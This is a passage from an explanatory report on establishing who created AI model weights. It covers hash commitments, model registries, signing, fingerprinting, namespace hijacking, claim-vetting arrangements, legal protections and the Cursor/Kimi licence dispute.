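Alder gives the judge all three inputs, and the judge recalculates the code and gets the same result. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find other inputs that produce the same code, so Alder must have had exactly these weights by 1 March. Including the name prevents Birch from copying the code and claiming it, because Birch can't supply matching inputs that contain its own name.

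None of this shows that Alder trained Heron. A contractor might have copied the weights from Birch in February and taken them to Alder. If Birch saw no need to post a code before its release, a judge who simply favors the earlier date would wrongly name Alder as Heron's creator.

The judge should ask both companies for material from before 1 March. Suppose Birch produces a checkpoint that it says it saved in January. The date on the file proves little because anyone can edit it, but the judge can repeat part of the training and check whether the checkpoint develops as Birch recorded. A cloud provider's billing records would also help, since they would be harder for Birch to fake than its internal logs. If Alder has nothing earlier than the finished weights, its claim looks weak.

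Birch could have made this much easier by posting a code for the random starting weights, then another for each checkpoint as it was saved. Codes posted on 5 January, 20 January and 10 February would have given Birch a dated history that a thief arriving in late February couldn't match. An insider with access from the start could still post the same series under another name. The judge would then have to rely on contracts, payments and witnesses.

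Posting a code also takes little effort, so a dishonest accuser could register thousands of different sets of test inputs and later reveal only the one that happened to match Nightjar. The judge therefore needs to know how many sets the accuser registered.

### Proving authorship after staying anonymous

Someone who wants to release a model anonymously and claim it later can use the same kind of code. They make the code from inputs that include their real name, post it before uploading the model, and reveal the inputs when they are ready. They need to post the code first because, after the upload, anyone who downloads the weights can make an equally valid code using their own name.

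The secret number protects the creator's anonymity. Without it, anyone with the public weights could combine them with the names of likely creators and see which name reproduced the code. A random 256-bit number makes such guessing infeasible. The creator must keep both the number and an exact copy of the original weights to be able to prove what the code contains.

Revealing the inputs shows that whoever made the code had the weights before the release, but that person could be a thief. The person who leaked Miqu, for example, could have posted such a code first and later passed this check. A prankster could also put a famous researcher's name in the code, so a judge should seek confirmation from the person named. An anonymous creator who expects a dispute should post codes for the starting weights and intermediate checkpoints too.

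The creator can also use a digital signature, by publishing a public key with the model and keeping the matching private key. They can then sign updates or answer questions as the same person without giving a name. However, someone else can steal or buy the private key, whereas nobody can change the name inside a code that is already public.

The creator can also hold back a better version of the model. Only a quantized version of Miqu leaked, and commenters on Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* asked Mensch to release the original 16-bit weights. One pointed out that converting the leaked file back to 16 bits doesn't recover them. A claimant with the originals could give them to a judge, who would quantize them the same way and compare the result with the public file.

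A match wouldn't be conclusive, since a forger could change the public weights by random amounts too small to survive rounding. But the real original should usually perform a little better than its compressed copy, and random changes shouldn't produce that improvement. This check could help even a creator who forgot to post a code before the upload, as long as nobody else had taken the original weights.

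## What do registries record, and what do they miss?

A judge choosing between two claimants would like a record that neither of them controls. Several kinds of registry keep such records, but they link different things:

| Registry | What an entry links |
|---|---|
| Model hub | An account to uploaded files and, optionally, a parent model |
| Signing log | A key or an account to exact files |
| Blockchain registry | A blockchain address to a hash and a time |
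| Government register | A company to its legal obligations |
| Fingerprint database | A known model to traits that its derivatives usually keep |

None of these entries directly shows who trained a model.

### How often uploaders name a parent

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent in an optional tag, which the site doesn't verify. The claim that over 60% of models there declare no parent seems to go back to a 2024 analysis of about 800,000 models by Horwitz and colleagues. About 36% had no model card, and the language model Llama 3 classified roughly 35% of the remaining cards as having no useful information about the parent. Together, that makes about 59% with a missing or uninformative card. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* later gave "over 60%" as the share with no documentation at all, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite it for the share with no documented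 parentage.

Later counts suggest that the figure overstates how many models lack cards and understates how many lack a declared parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, so about a third had none. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29.6% of the 1.92 million models on the site in August 2025 declared a base model, so about 70% did not. Some of those have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but nobody knows how many.

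A card that mentions a parent may skip a generation. Horwitz and colleagues read a random sample of 500 cards and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent. Many named only the original base model. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards tend to get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Documentation therefore gets worse further down a lineage, where an investigator needs it most. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing tags by hand.

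Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that same date, so the dates can't be used to tell which of two older models appeared first.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. A bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a product. About 73% of the lists included a licence and 39% included a training dataset. Practically all named a supplier, but the tool presumably takes that from the account name. If so, a re-uploaded copy of Heron would list the re-uploader as its supplier.

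The same confusion affects statistics about who makes popular models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* can follow parent tags to credit a download to the developer of the original base model, but it credits the uploader when there is no tag. The account lmstudio-community, which mainly publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%) among models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

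*Economies of Open Intelligence* also found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This makes it harder to choose good control models for tests of origin.

### Licences without names

Licence files should be a better record of who made a model than tags are. The MIT and BSD licences, like the Apache 2.0 licence in the Rio case, require anyone who redistributes a model to keep the licence text and any copyright notice, which names the rights holder. If everyone complied, a copied model would include its maker's name.

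Jewitt and colleagues checked whether this happens by tracing 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to a GitHub application that uses the model. The chains included 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. The researchers then selected the chains in which the dataset, model and application all had one of these licences, and searched the files for the licence text and notices.

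| | Number checked | Full licence text | Notice naming a rights holder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models lacked the licence text, and only 197 of the 4,077 named a rights holder. Large organisations did no better. Of the 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, 7 had both the licence text and a notice naming the rights holder. Jewitt and colleagues think site design explains much of the difference between models and applications. GitHub users expect a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users pick a licence label for the model card.

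The notices that did exist rarely reached the next stage. A dataset's notice appeared in the model in 16 of 58 cases (28%), and a model's notice appeared in the application in 121 of 2,104 (6%). The 6% figure probably makes licence violations look more common than they are. Jewitt and colleagues identified applications by looking for code that loads a model, and many such programs download the model from Hugging Face when they run. Their developers aren't redistributing the weights, so they may not have to include a notice.

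The audit also didn't measure how often a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's notice, which would matter more for identifying weights. It can't be often, since so few models have a notice.

### When an account name changes hands

In May 2026 somebody uploaded malware to Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitating OpenAI's openai/privacy-filter. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo* (2026), the uploader copied OpenAI's description word for word, and the fake reached the site's trending list before Hugging Face disabled it. A careful user could have spotted the fake by its account name, because two accounts can't have the same name at the same time.

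Over a longer period, though, the same name can belong to different people. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone else can register its name. In their fictional example, a company called DentalAI releases a model called toothfAIry and later deletes its account. A stranger then registers the company's old name and uploads different weights as DentalAI/toothfAIry, so programs that download the model by name get the stranger's file.

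Somebody can take over a model's old address even after the model has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, but the redirect stops working once somebody registers the old owner's name and recreates the model there. Users may not notice the switch, since their programs keep working.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed. On both services, they gained access to the machine that ran their replacement model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose author no longer exists, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained.

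Old attribution records can therefore become wrong without anyone editing them. A parent tag contains only an account name and a model name, so if a 2023 fine-tune lists DentalAI/toothfAIry as its parent, the tag now leads to the stranger's weights. Also recording the revision, a long code that identifies one version of the files, would prevent this mistake because the stranger's files would have a different code.

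Hugging Face could also stop people from reusing well-known names. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, when an owner renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the pairing of the old account name with the name of any repository that people copied more than 100 times in the previous week. On Hugging Face, leaving an account unused shouldn't free its name, since an undated reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username* says the site neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. It is less clear what happens when an organisation changes its name. In the 2026 thread *How to change your username*, a user who had searched the documentation reported finding a promise of redirects for individual models but not for organisations.

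### Signing a model

A signature links files to a key or account more securely than a web page does. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a method for signing models. It can use ordinary keys or Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the process has six steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
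2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and the software creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to that account. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest with the private key and then discards the key, so nobody can steal it later.
5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log with the time.
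6. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes, check the signature and the log entry, and see whether the certificate names the account they expected.

The log has to be hard to alter, or its dates would be worthless. Sigstore's log combines the entries' hashes in pairs until only one remains. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with H as the hash function,

root = H(H(H(*a*), H(*b*)), H(H(*c*), H(*d*)))

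If the log's operator secretly changes *b*, the root changes, and anyone who kept the old root can detect the change. To prove that *b* is in the log, the operator only has to supply H(*a*) and the combined hash of *c* and *d*. With a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with access to a particular account signed these exact files, and the log shows when. This works well for a customer who wants Heron and knows which account should have signed it, but somebody with an unknown file doesn't know which account to expect. Even a valid signature wouldn't establish who made the weights, because a thief can replace the original signature with their own.

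Signatures would be better evidence of who created a model if developers made them during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed record of a model's datasets, training environment and hashes while the model trains. Atlas (unrelated to the proposed map of public models) uses secure hardware and public logs to record a model's development. Such records would be harder to fake than a signature on the finished file but, like proof-of-learning, they can't help identify who made a model that was trained without them.

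### Looking up a hash

A blockchain registry holds much the same evidence as a signing log, but many computers keep copies of it, so it is hard for any one operator to delete or backdate an entry. Each entry links a hash to an address, a string of characters controlled by whoever has the matching private key. The address doesn't have to reveal anyone's name.

The blog post *Model Weight Registry* recommends that each entry record the file's path, revision, format, size and hash, along with the issuer's signature. Each entry should also state that it identifies only the bytes and proves nothing about the model's licence or safety. The post notes that a signature does not make a false entry true. It also warns against confusing a file's ordinary hash with the identifiers that some storage networks use, which depend on how the network divides the file. Someone who searches for the wrong one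 could fail to find even an unaltered model.

Looking up hashes can still catch people who re-upload files unchanged. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, identifies each model by its hash. After a policy change, it deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, and the researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic kept a list that included the hashes. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, people re-uploaded some of these models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Anyone with the list can recognise an unaltered file by its hash, even under a new name.

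### Government registers

Governments usually register companies and products so that they know whom to hold responsible. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries for the most capable AI models. Developers would register each model before deploying it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. They would report the model's size and architecture, the computing power and data used to build it, its security measures and the results of safety tests. Developers that failed to comply would be fined based on their annual turnover.

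The recommended contents don't include a hash or fingerprint of the weights. This is strange because the proposal would also require companies that use other developers' models to check that those models are registered. A company with a file called Heron could look up the name but couldn't tell whether the file was the registered model. McKernon and colleagues mention a US database that gives medical devices unique identifiers, and a hash would similarly identify an unaltered weights file.

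A model's size and architecture could narrow the search for its developer, but many models share a design. Outsiders also might not be able to search entries that the government keeps confidential. The proposal lets developers maintain full information for only the most capable models in a family, so a smaller model might have no useful entry.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring information useful for identifying weights. Developers of general-purpose models must document a model's architecture, size, release date, licence and training, and provide this to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation form in the voluntary code of practice includes a field for a hash, if one is available, although the Act doesn't require one. The form also has a field for any general-purpose models that the new one modifies.

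However, the Act exempts many open-source models from this documentation, and those are the easiest to copy. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations generally lose the exemption, and their developers must notify the European Commission. Somebody who lightly alters a model will probably never have to file anything, because under the Commission's guidelines they normally become the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. An official with an unidentified model file would also need to suspect a particular developer before asking for that developer's documents.

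China's rules apply to services more than to files. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities, who publish lists of the services that have completed the process. Applications built on another company's registered model must display that model's name and filing number. This could help with a case like Composer 2, where a company puts its own product name on somebody else's model, although the displayed name is only the company's own claim. It wouldn't help with an anonymous weights file, which has no service or company attached.

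New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of frontier models to register. The register will help officials find the company responsible for Heron once they have worked out by other means that Nightjar is Heron.

### Following one altered copy

Suppose Heron's developer released it on Hugging Face with a full licence and copyright notice, signed the files, posted their hashes on a blockchain and registered with every relevant government. Someone then downloads Heron, fine-tunes it for an afternoon and uploads it from a new account as Nightjar, without the parent tag, licence or signature.

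| Registry | Would it identify Nightjar as a copy of Heron? |
|---|---|
| Model hub | No, because the uploader left the parent tag empty |
| Signing log | No, because fine-tuning changed the hashes |
| Blockchain registry | No, because it also depends on matching hashes |
| Government register | No, although Nightjar's size and design might narrow the search |
| Fingerprint database | Yes, if Heron is in the database |

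A tool such as modelDNA would compare samples of the two models' weights and find them almost identical. Once the investigator has the name Heron, the other registries become useful. The hub page shows which account released Heron, the signature confirms that the company's own account signed it, and the government register lists whom to contact.

modelDNA could also help if the uploader had lied about the parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir designed it to compare any declared parent with the one it detects, and to report an inconsistency only when the weights strongly contradict the claim. It doesn't treat an empty tag as a false claim, which seems fair because many honest uploaders leave the tag empty.

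modelDNA's fingerprint database covers only 37 base models. If Heron were a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen and not in the database, the tool would probably match Nightjar to Qwen. That match would be correct but incomplete, because it would credit Alibaba and leave out Heron's developer. The tool would therefore help small developers least, since they mostly fine-tune other people's models. Adding every fine-tune on Hugging Face would solve this problem, but each added model would create another chance of a false match.

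A public database also can't include a model that its developer has kept private, unless the developer submits a fingerprint. Submitting one would be practical because modelDNA's fingerprints are small and don't reveal the full weights. If the model later leaked, an investigator could match it to the fingerprint without the developer's copy. But a thief could submit the same fingerprint first, so the database's operator would have to decide what proof to require before attaching a name to it.

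## Should anyone be able to claim a model, or should claims be vetted first?

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and claim to have made it, and the site doesn't check. At the other extreme, an authority could require proof of authorship before a model goes online. The choice matters most to small developers, who have the most trouble proving a claim and getting anyone to listen.

Suppose a hobbyist known only as Wren fine-tunes a public model and uploads the result as Heron. A month later, a large company downloads Heron, renames it Nightjar and releases it as its own work. Wren's options depend on how the host handles claims.

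### Four ways to handle a claim

Under open declaration, the company can claim Nightjar just by writing on a web page that it trained the model, and the claim appears at once. Wren can publish a comparison of the two models' weights, but nobody has to read it or act on it. IplanRio quickly corrected Rio's model card after Nex-AGI complained, but Nex-AGI is an established lab, and a complaint from an unknown account could easily go unnoticed.

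A second arrangement, open declaration with later challenge, starts the same way but lets Wren dispute the claim. The host marks Nightjar's authorship as disputed and asks both sides for evidence. An examiner compares the weights, then asks who can produce a dated commitment and earlier checkpoints. Wren can supply these without giving a real name. If the company has nothing older than the finished weights, the examiner should credit Wren. But the company could also use this procedure against Wren, perhaps by choosing test inputs that make independent models look like copies, so the examiner should choose the tests.

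With verified publishers, the host checks who controls an account and gives it a badge. A company might prove that it owns its web domain, and an individual might show an identity document. The host doesn't check who trained the model, so the company would get a badge and Wren, who wants to stay anonymous, would not. Many visitors would trust the wrong page. Wren could at least use the badge to identify the company and complain about it. A trusted third party could also check Wren's identity and vouch for the pseudonym, but Wren would have to rely on that party to keep the secret.

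Under the strictest arrangement, a reviewer must approve each new model before anyone can download it. The reviewer compares the model with those already approved and asks for training records. If Heron had been approved this way, the reviewer would recognise Nightjar as a copy and block it. But the reviewer might have turned Wren away for refusing to give a name. If Wren then released Heron somewhere else, the company could get Nightjar approved, and the reviewer would later treat Heron as the copy. Approval therefore protects creators well if they are willing to identify themselves, but it can leave anonymous creators worse off than having no system at all.

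### Who pays for mistakes

The table shows who bears the cost when each arrangement goes wrong.

| Arrangement | False claim | Missed copy | Wrongly refused creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open declaration | The real creator and users who believe the claim | The real creator | No cost, because the host refuses nobody |
| Later challenge | The real creator, until a challenge succeeds | Creators who don't notice the copy or can't prove their case | A creator who loses a dispute and the credit with it |
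| Verified publishers | Users who mistake the badge for proof of authorship, and the real creator | The real creator, who at least knows whom to pursue if the copier has a badge | Creators without a badge, who get less attention |
| Approval before distribution | The real creator, whose own model the reviewer may then block | The real creator and users who trust the approval | The creator, who can't publish, and people who would have used the model |

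When most claims are honest, vetting every claim can block more honest claims than false ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 claims are false. A reviewer who catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of honest ones would stop 90 false claims but reject 198 honest ones.

Now suppose the same reviewer examines only disputed claims, and people dispute 80 of the false claims and 100 of the honest ones. The reviewer would catch 72 false claims and wrongly reject only two honest developers. These numbers are invented, but the advantage holds whenever false claims are rare and people dispute them more often than honest ones. With 180 cases to examine instead of 10,000, the reviewer could also spend much more time on each.

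The weakness is the 20 false claims that nobody disputes. Their victims are likely to be people like Wren, who may never see the copy or may not want to challenge a company. Even a successful challenge comes after the company has had weeks of publicity.

A host could discourage baseless challenges by taking a deposit that the challenger loses if the challenge fails. If winning is worth *B*, the deposit is *D* and the chance of winning is *q*, a challenge pays on average when

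q × B > (1 − q) × D

With *B* at $1,000 and *D* at $100, a baseless challenge with a 5% chance of success loses $45 on average, while an honest one with a 90% chance gains $890. But if discrediting a rival is worth $10,000 to a company, even the baseless challenge is worth making. A larger deposit would deter the company but might also deter Wren, so the host should probably waive deposits for people who can't afford them and penalise repeated bad challenges instead.

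### What individual creators want

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image-generation models. Seventeen of them also had full-time jobs. All 19 built on existing models, as Wren did. They wanted credit for their work, and many wanted legal ownership of it. Nine worried about other creators drawing attention away from them, for example by releasing similar models. One feared having neither the manpower nor the legal evidence to respond if somebody else claimed a model.

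That is a good argument for helping creators with disputes, but the interviews also give reasons to be wary of stricter control. Three participants thought legal penalties for failing to give credit would make people less willing to share. One of them added that complicated steps for getting permission to use a model would hurt newcomers, who learn by experimenting with other people's work. All three had also linked ownership to their own future careers, so they weren't simply against ownership.

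Twelve participants agreed that platforms must ban models capable of serious harm, and seven suggested a single licence that platforms, governments and AI companies would all recognise. One worried that provenance information in watermarks could compromise creators' privacy.

Six participants shared their models only in private groups, mostly with people they knew. Some of these communities expel members who copy another member's model, which one participant described as a serious deterrent. This kind of vetting takes little effort, because members check a person once and then rely on trust. But it doesn't help an outsider like Wren, and Kang and colleagues found that communities didn't strictly enforce rules against harmful models unless their own members were affected.

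These creators would struggle to provide full proof of origin. Many had collected images from the internet without confirming the licences. One said there were no "authentic models" on Civitai, because people make them all from other models. A reviewer who required permission for every image and model used would probably reject many people who honestly claim only the last step in making a model.

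Creators' descriptions of a model's origins may be unreliable. Participants often saw attribution tools as a way to promote themselves, and Kang and colleagues warn that creators may exaggerate or leave out what they took from others. A host could therefore reasonably accept a creator's name without checking it, but compare weights to check the declared parent model.

The study is small, and people who make language models may have different concerns. The interviewers also didn't ask participants to choose among these four arrangements.

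### The case for open claims

Open claims take almost no money or effort to make, and creators can make them without giving anyone their name. They also allow independent checking. Anyone who suspects Nightjar can download it, compare it with Heron and publish the result. If a reviewer keeps the evidence confidential, outsiders have to trust the reviewer's work.

The most serious objection to requiring approval is that one body could exclude a creator everywhere. A creator mistakenly refused by one website can go to another, but a mistaken refusal by a national authority could end the project. The authority might also come under pressure to refuse people for reasons unrelated to authorship.

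*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. One option in the report was to have an agency review and approve a model's licence before the developer released the weights. The review was meant to control risk, but it could easily require developers to identify themselves too.

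In the United States, such a rule might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, and some have treated source code as protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that weights differ from source code because they give instructions to a machine rather than communicate with a person. On that view, weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and an approval rule would be easier to defend. The comparison is imperfect because people do study weights.

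### The case for vetting

Letting anyone claim a model saves the host work, partly because victims are left to deal with false claims. A copier can create a new account after every complaint, while the creator has to gather evidence each time. Checking claimants' identities makes repeated abuse harder and gives the victim someone to hold responsible. If the host also checks authorship, users can rely on the credit they see without investigating it themselves.

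Vetting is most valuable when a later correction can't undo the harm. By the time Hugging Face disabled the fake copy of OpenAI's privacy filter, for example, some people may already have run the malware. Checking the account's identity first might have prevented this. Scanning for malicious code would have been a more direct remedy, without requiring every honest uploader to give a name.

Authorities also want a responsible party. The House inquiry into Chinese open-weight models began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. It covers models inside business software and systems that handle sensitive information. A company that sells such a product is already easy to find, so officials could learn what they need to know by requiring it to disclose its base model, without registering every hobbyist.

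A host could avoid much of the conflict by treating publishing a file and claiming authorship as separate acts. It could let anyone upload a model immediately, but list the maker as unconfirmed until somebody provides evidence. Wren could earn a confirmed credit under a pseudonym by providing a dated commitment and training records. The company would need the same evidence for Nightjar, regardless of any badge on its account. For most models, this seems better than requiring approval before distribution, because a creator whose claim was wrongly refused could still publish the model without a confirmed credit.

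### Download forms

A developer can also control who gets the model. Hugging Face lets developers put the files behind a request form. Users log in, agree to share their contact details and accept any terms. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time.

If Wren had used a form, it might show that someone at the company downloaded Heron two weeks before Nightjar appeared. That would support Wren's account of which model came first and help show that the company agreed to Wren's terms.

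The record is only as accurate as the information people enter, and a copier can use a personal email address. The form also can't record who downloads the files once somebody re-uploads them elsewhere, as happened with LLaMA. The creator then has a list of possible sources of the leak, and usually needs a different mark in each copy to find the right one.

To get this evidence, the developer gives up some of the reach of an open release, and users lose their anonymity. A developer who approves requests by hand can also turn away researchers who want to check whether the model is a copy, so an examiner should be able to get access without the developer's approval.

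### Models that need permission to run

*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter form of control called OML, for "open-access, monetizable, loyal". Anyone could download an OML model and run it on their own computer, but it would work properly only with the owner's permission for each use.

The process begins with the user's prompt, *x*. The user's software computes a short summary of it, *h(x)*, such as a hash, and sends that to the owner's service. If the service approves, perhaps after a payment, it uses the owner's secret key *k* to produce a permission token:

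p = σ(h(x), k)

Here σ is the function that makes the token. The user gives the model both *x* and *p*. The answer should be nearly the same as the original model's if the token is valid, and useless if the token is missing, forged or issued for a different prompt.

This is difficult to achieve because the user has the files. If the model simply checked the token and then answered, the user could find the check and delete it. Cheng and colleagues therefore require that even somebody who can read all the weights and has bought a limited number of valid tokens can't feasibly build a copy that works without tokens. The limit matters because somebody with enough paid answers could train a substitute by distillation.

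OML gives up much of what people value in open weights. The owner can stop issuing tokens, and the model becomes useless if the service shuts down. Fine-tuning also requires the owner's approval. Safety also conflicts with privacy, because the owner can't tell from a hash alone whether a prompt is dangerous, but the prompt is no longer private if the owner receives enough information to judge it.

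A token also doesn't prove authorship. Cheng and colleagues list the secret key under "proof-of-ownership", but the key proves only that its holder controls the protected version. If the company stole Heron's ordinary weights, it could convert them to OML with its own key and charge Wren to use the model.

### What a successful claim is worth

Even if everyone accepts that Wren trained Heron, Wren may have no legal right to stop the company from using it. US copyright requires a human author, and training produces weights automatically. The US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, says that weights are unlikely to qualify and that, as of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in them. Weights are also unlikely to be patentable, because they are bare numbers.

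Copyright can still protect things that people wrote, such as the code and documentation that come with a model. If the company copied Heron's model card word for word, Wren might have a better claim over the card than over the weights. The company could avoid that claim by writing a new card.

The European Union has a separate right that protects investment in databases. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* points out that a protected database must be arranged systematically or methodically, and such an arrangement may be hard to find in weights. A program can easily look up a particular weight, but the number means nothing to a person. But the definition of a database is fairly broad, since the EU's highest court has accepted that a topographical map can be one. The United States has no equivalent right.

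Trade-secret law is more promising for private models. Written Description (2025), a law blog, says weights can potentially be trade secrets. According to Chambers, the information must be valuable because it isn't generally known, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law could therefore help a company whose employee or customer leaks its weights, but not Wren, who published Heron for anyone to download.

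Licences can require credit as well as restrict use. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama". But open-source licences get most of their force from copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point and likewise finds no settled precedent for weights. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, a person who ignores the licence may not be infringing anything.

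A licence may still be enforceable as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If the company accepted Wren's terms on a download form, Wren could argue that the company broke its promise, but somebody who later downloads Nightjar from the company made no promise to Wren. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying something copyright doesn't protect. A promise to credit Wren might be easier to enforce, since it doesn't forbid copying, but that is far from certain. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that no model creator had yet sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use.

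Claiming a model can also create legal trouble. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, and merely reproduces it on request, creating the model is itself an infringement. So is making another copy of the model, for example by downloading it to a company server. If Wren trained Heron on other people's images without permission, the records that prove Wren made Heron could help the owners of those images sue. An examiner should let Wren submit them in confidence and ask for only what the dispute requires.

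A successful claim may therefore help Wren's reputation more than it would help Wren in court. Under its own rules, the host can correct the credit or remove Nightjar even if Wren has no copyright.

### Takedown notices

The usual way to get copied material removed from a US website is to send the host a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The complainant must identify the protected work and the material to remove, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. They must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the copyright owner. The host doesn't have to decide who is right. If it removes the material promptly, the law generally protects it from paying damages for its users' infringement.

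The uploader can answer with a counter-notice. To keep its protection from the uploader's claims, the host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant goes to court first.

This procedure has two problems for Wren. If the notice concerned the weights, Wren would have to claim a copyright that may not exist. The company could also send a notice first, claiming that Heron is a copy of Nightjar, and the host might remove Heron, the original model, without comparing the two.

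Wren could file a counter-notice to get Heron restored, but would have to give a name and address and accept the authority of a US court. The host would pass the counter-notice on to the company that complained. A false notice could therefore force Wren to choose between restoring Heron and staying anonymous, even if the company never intends to sue.

The DMCA makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes. However, proving that a company knew its claim was false would be expensive, and a company that sincerely but wrongly believed its weights were protected by copyright might escape liability. Hosts could limit abuse by comparing the claimant's model with the accused one when they receive a notice. They could also let a lawyer or other agent handle informal complaints for an anonymous developer.

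### Cursor and the Kimi licence

The dispute over Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, shows how a credit requirement works in practice. Kimi K2.5's licence adds one condition to the standard MIT licence. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in their interface.

Financial Express reported that Cursor's annual revenue had passed $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold. If the licence's ordinary terms applied, Cursor should have displayed the name, and mentioning Kimi in a blog post would not have been enough.

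The developer who spotted the Kimi identifier was lucky. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection and that Cursor soon blocked it again.

According to vc.ru's *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2*, a Moonshot researcher reported that Composer 2's tokenizer matched Kimi's exactly. The researcher accused Cursor of ignoring the licence and failing to pay, but the post later disappeared. A matching tokenizer is useful evidence, but weaker than matching weights, because a developer can use another company's tokenizer in a new model. The article wrongly says the licence bans commercial use in large services. The added condition only requires those services to display the model's name.

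Unlike its researcher, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and confirmed that the use was authorised. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks AI, a firm that hosts models. If that agreement replaced the display requirement, as it may have, Cursor did not break a promise by leaving out Kimi's name. VentureBeat is therefore right to say only that Cursor may not have met the requirement.

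Moonshot could waive the condition because it exists for Moonshot's benefit. Cursor's customers also had an interest in knowing what they were using, but the licence gave them no say. So if credit is also meant to serve the public, private licences alone can't ensure it.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5, and says the company chose the model after testing its knowledge of code and considering how efficiently it would run. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the company used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5 in May.

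Moonshot has since asked for more than credit in its licence for Kimi K3, the model it released in July. If a business sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026). Anyone can still download the weights.

Giving credit can also hurt the company that gives it. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor kept quiet partly because it wanted investors to see it as an AI research company, and partly because Kimi is Chinese. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the House committees in November that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Companies with similar worries may prefer to hide a model's origin, so a credit requirement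 needs a way to check the models of companies that don't disclose it.
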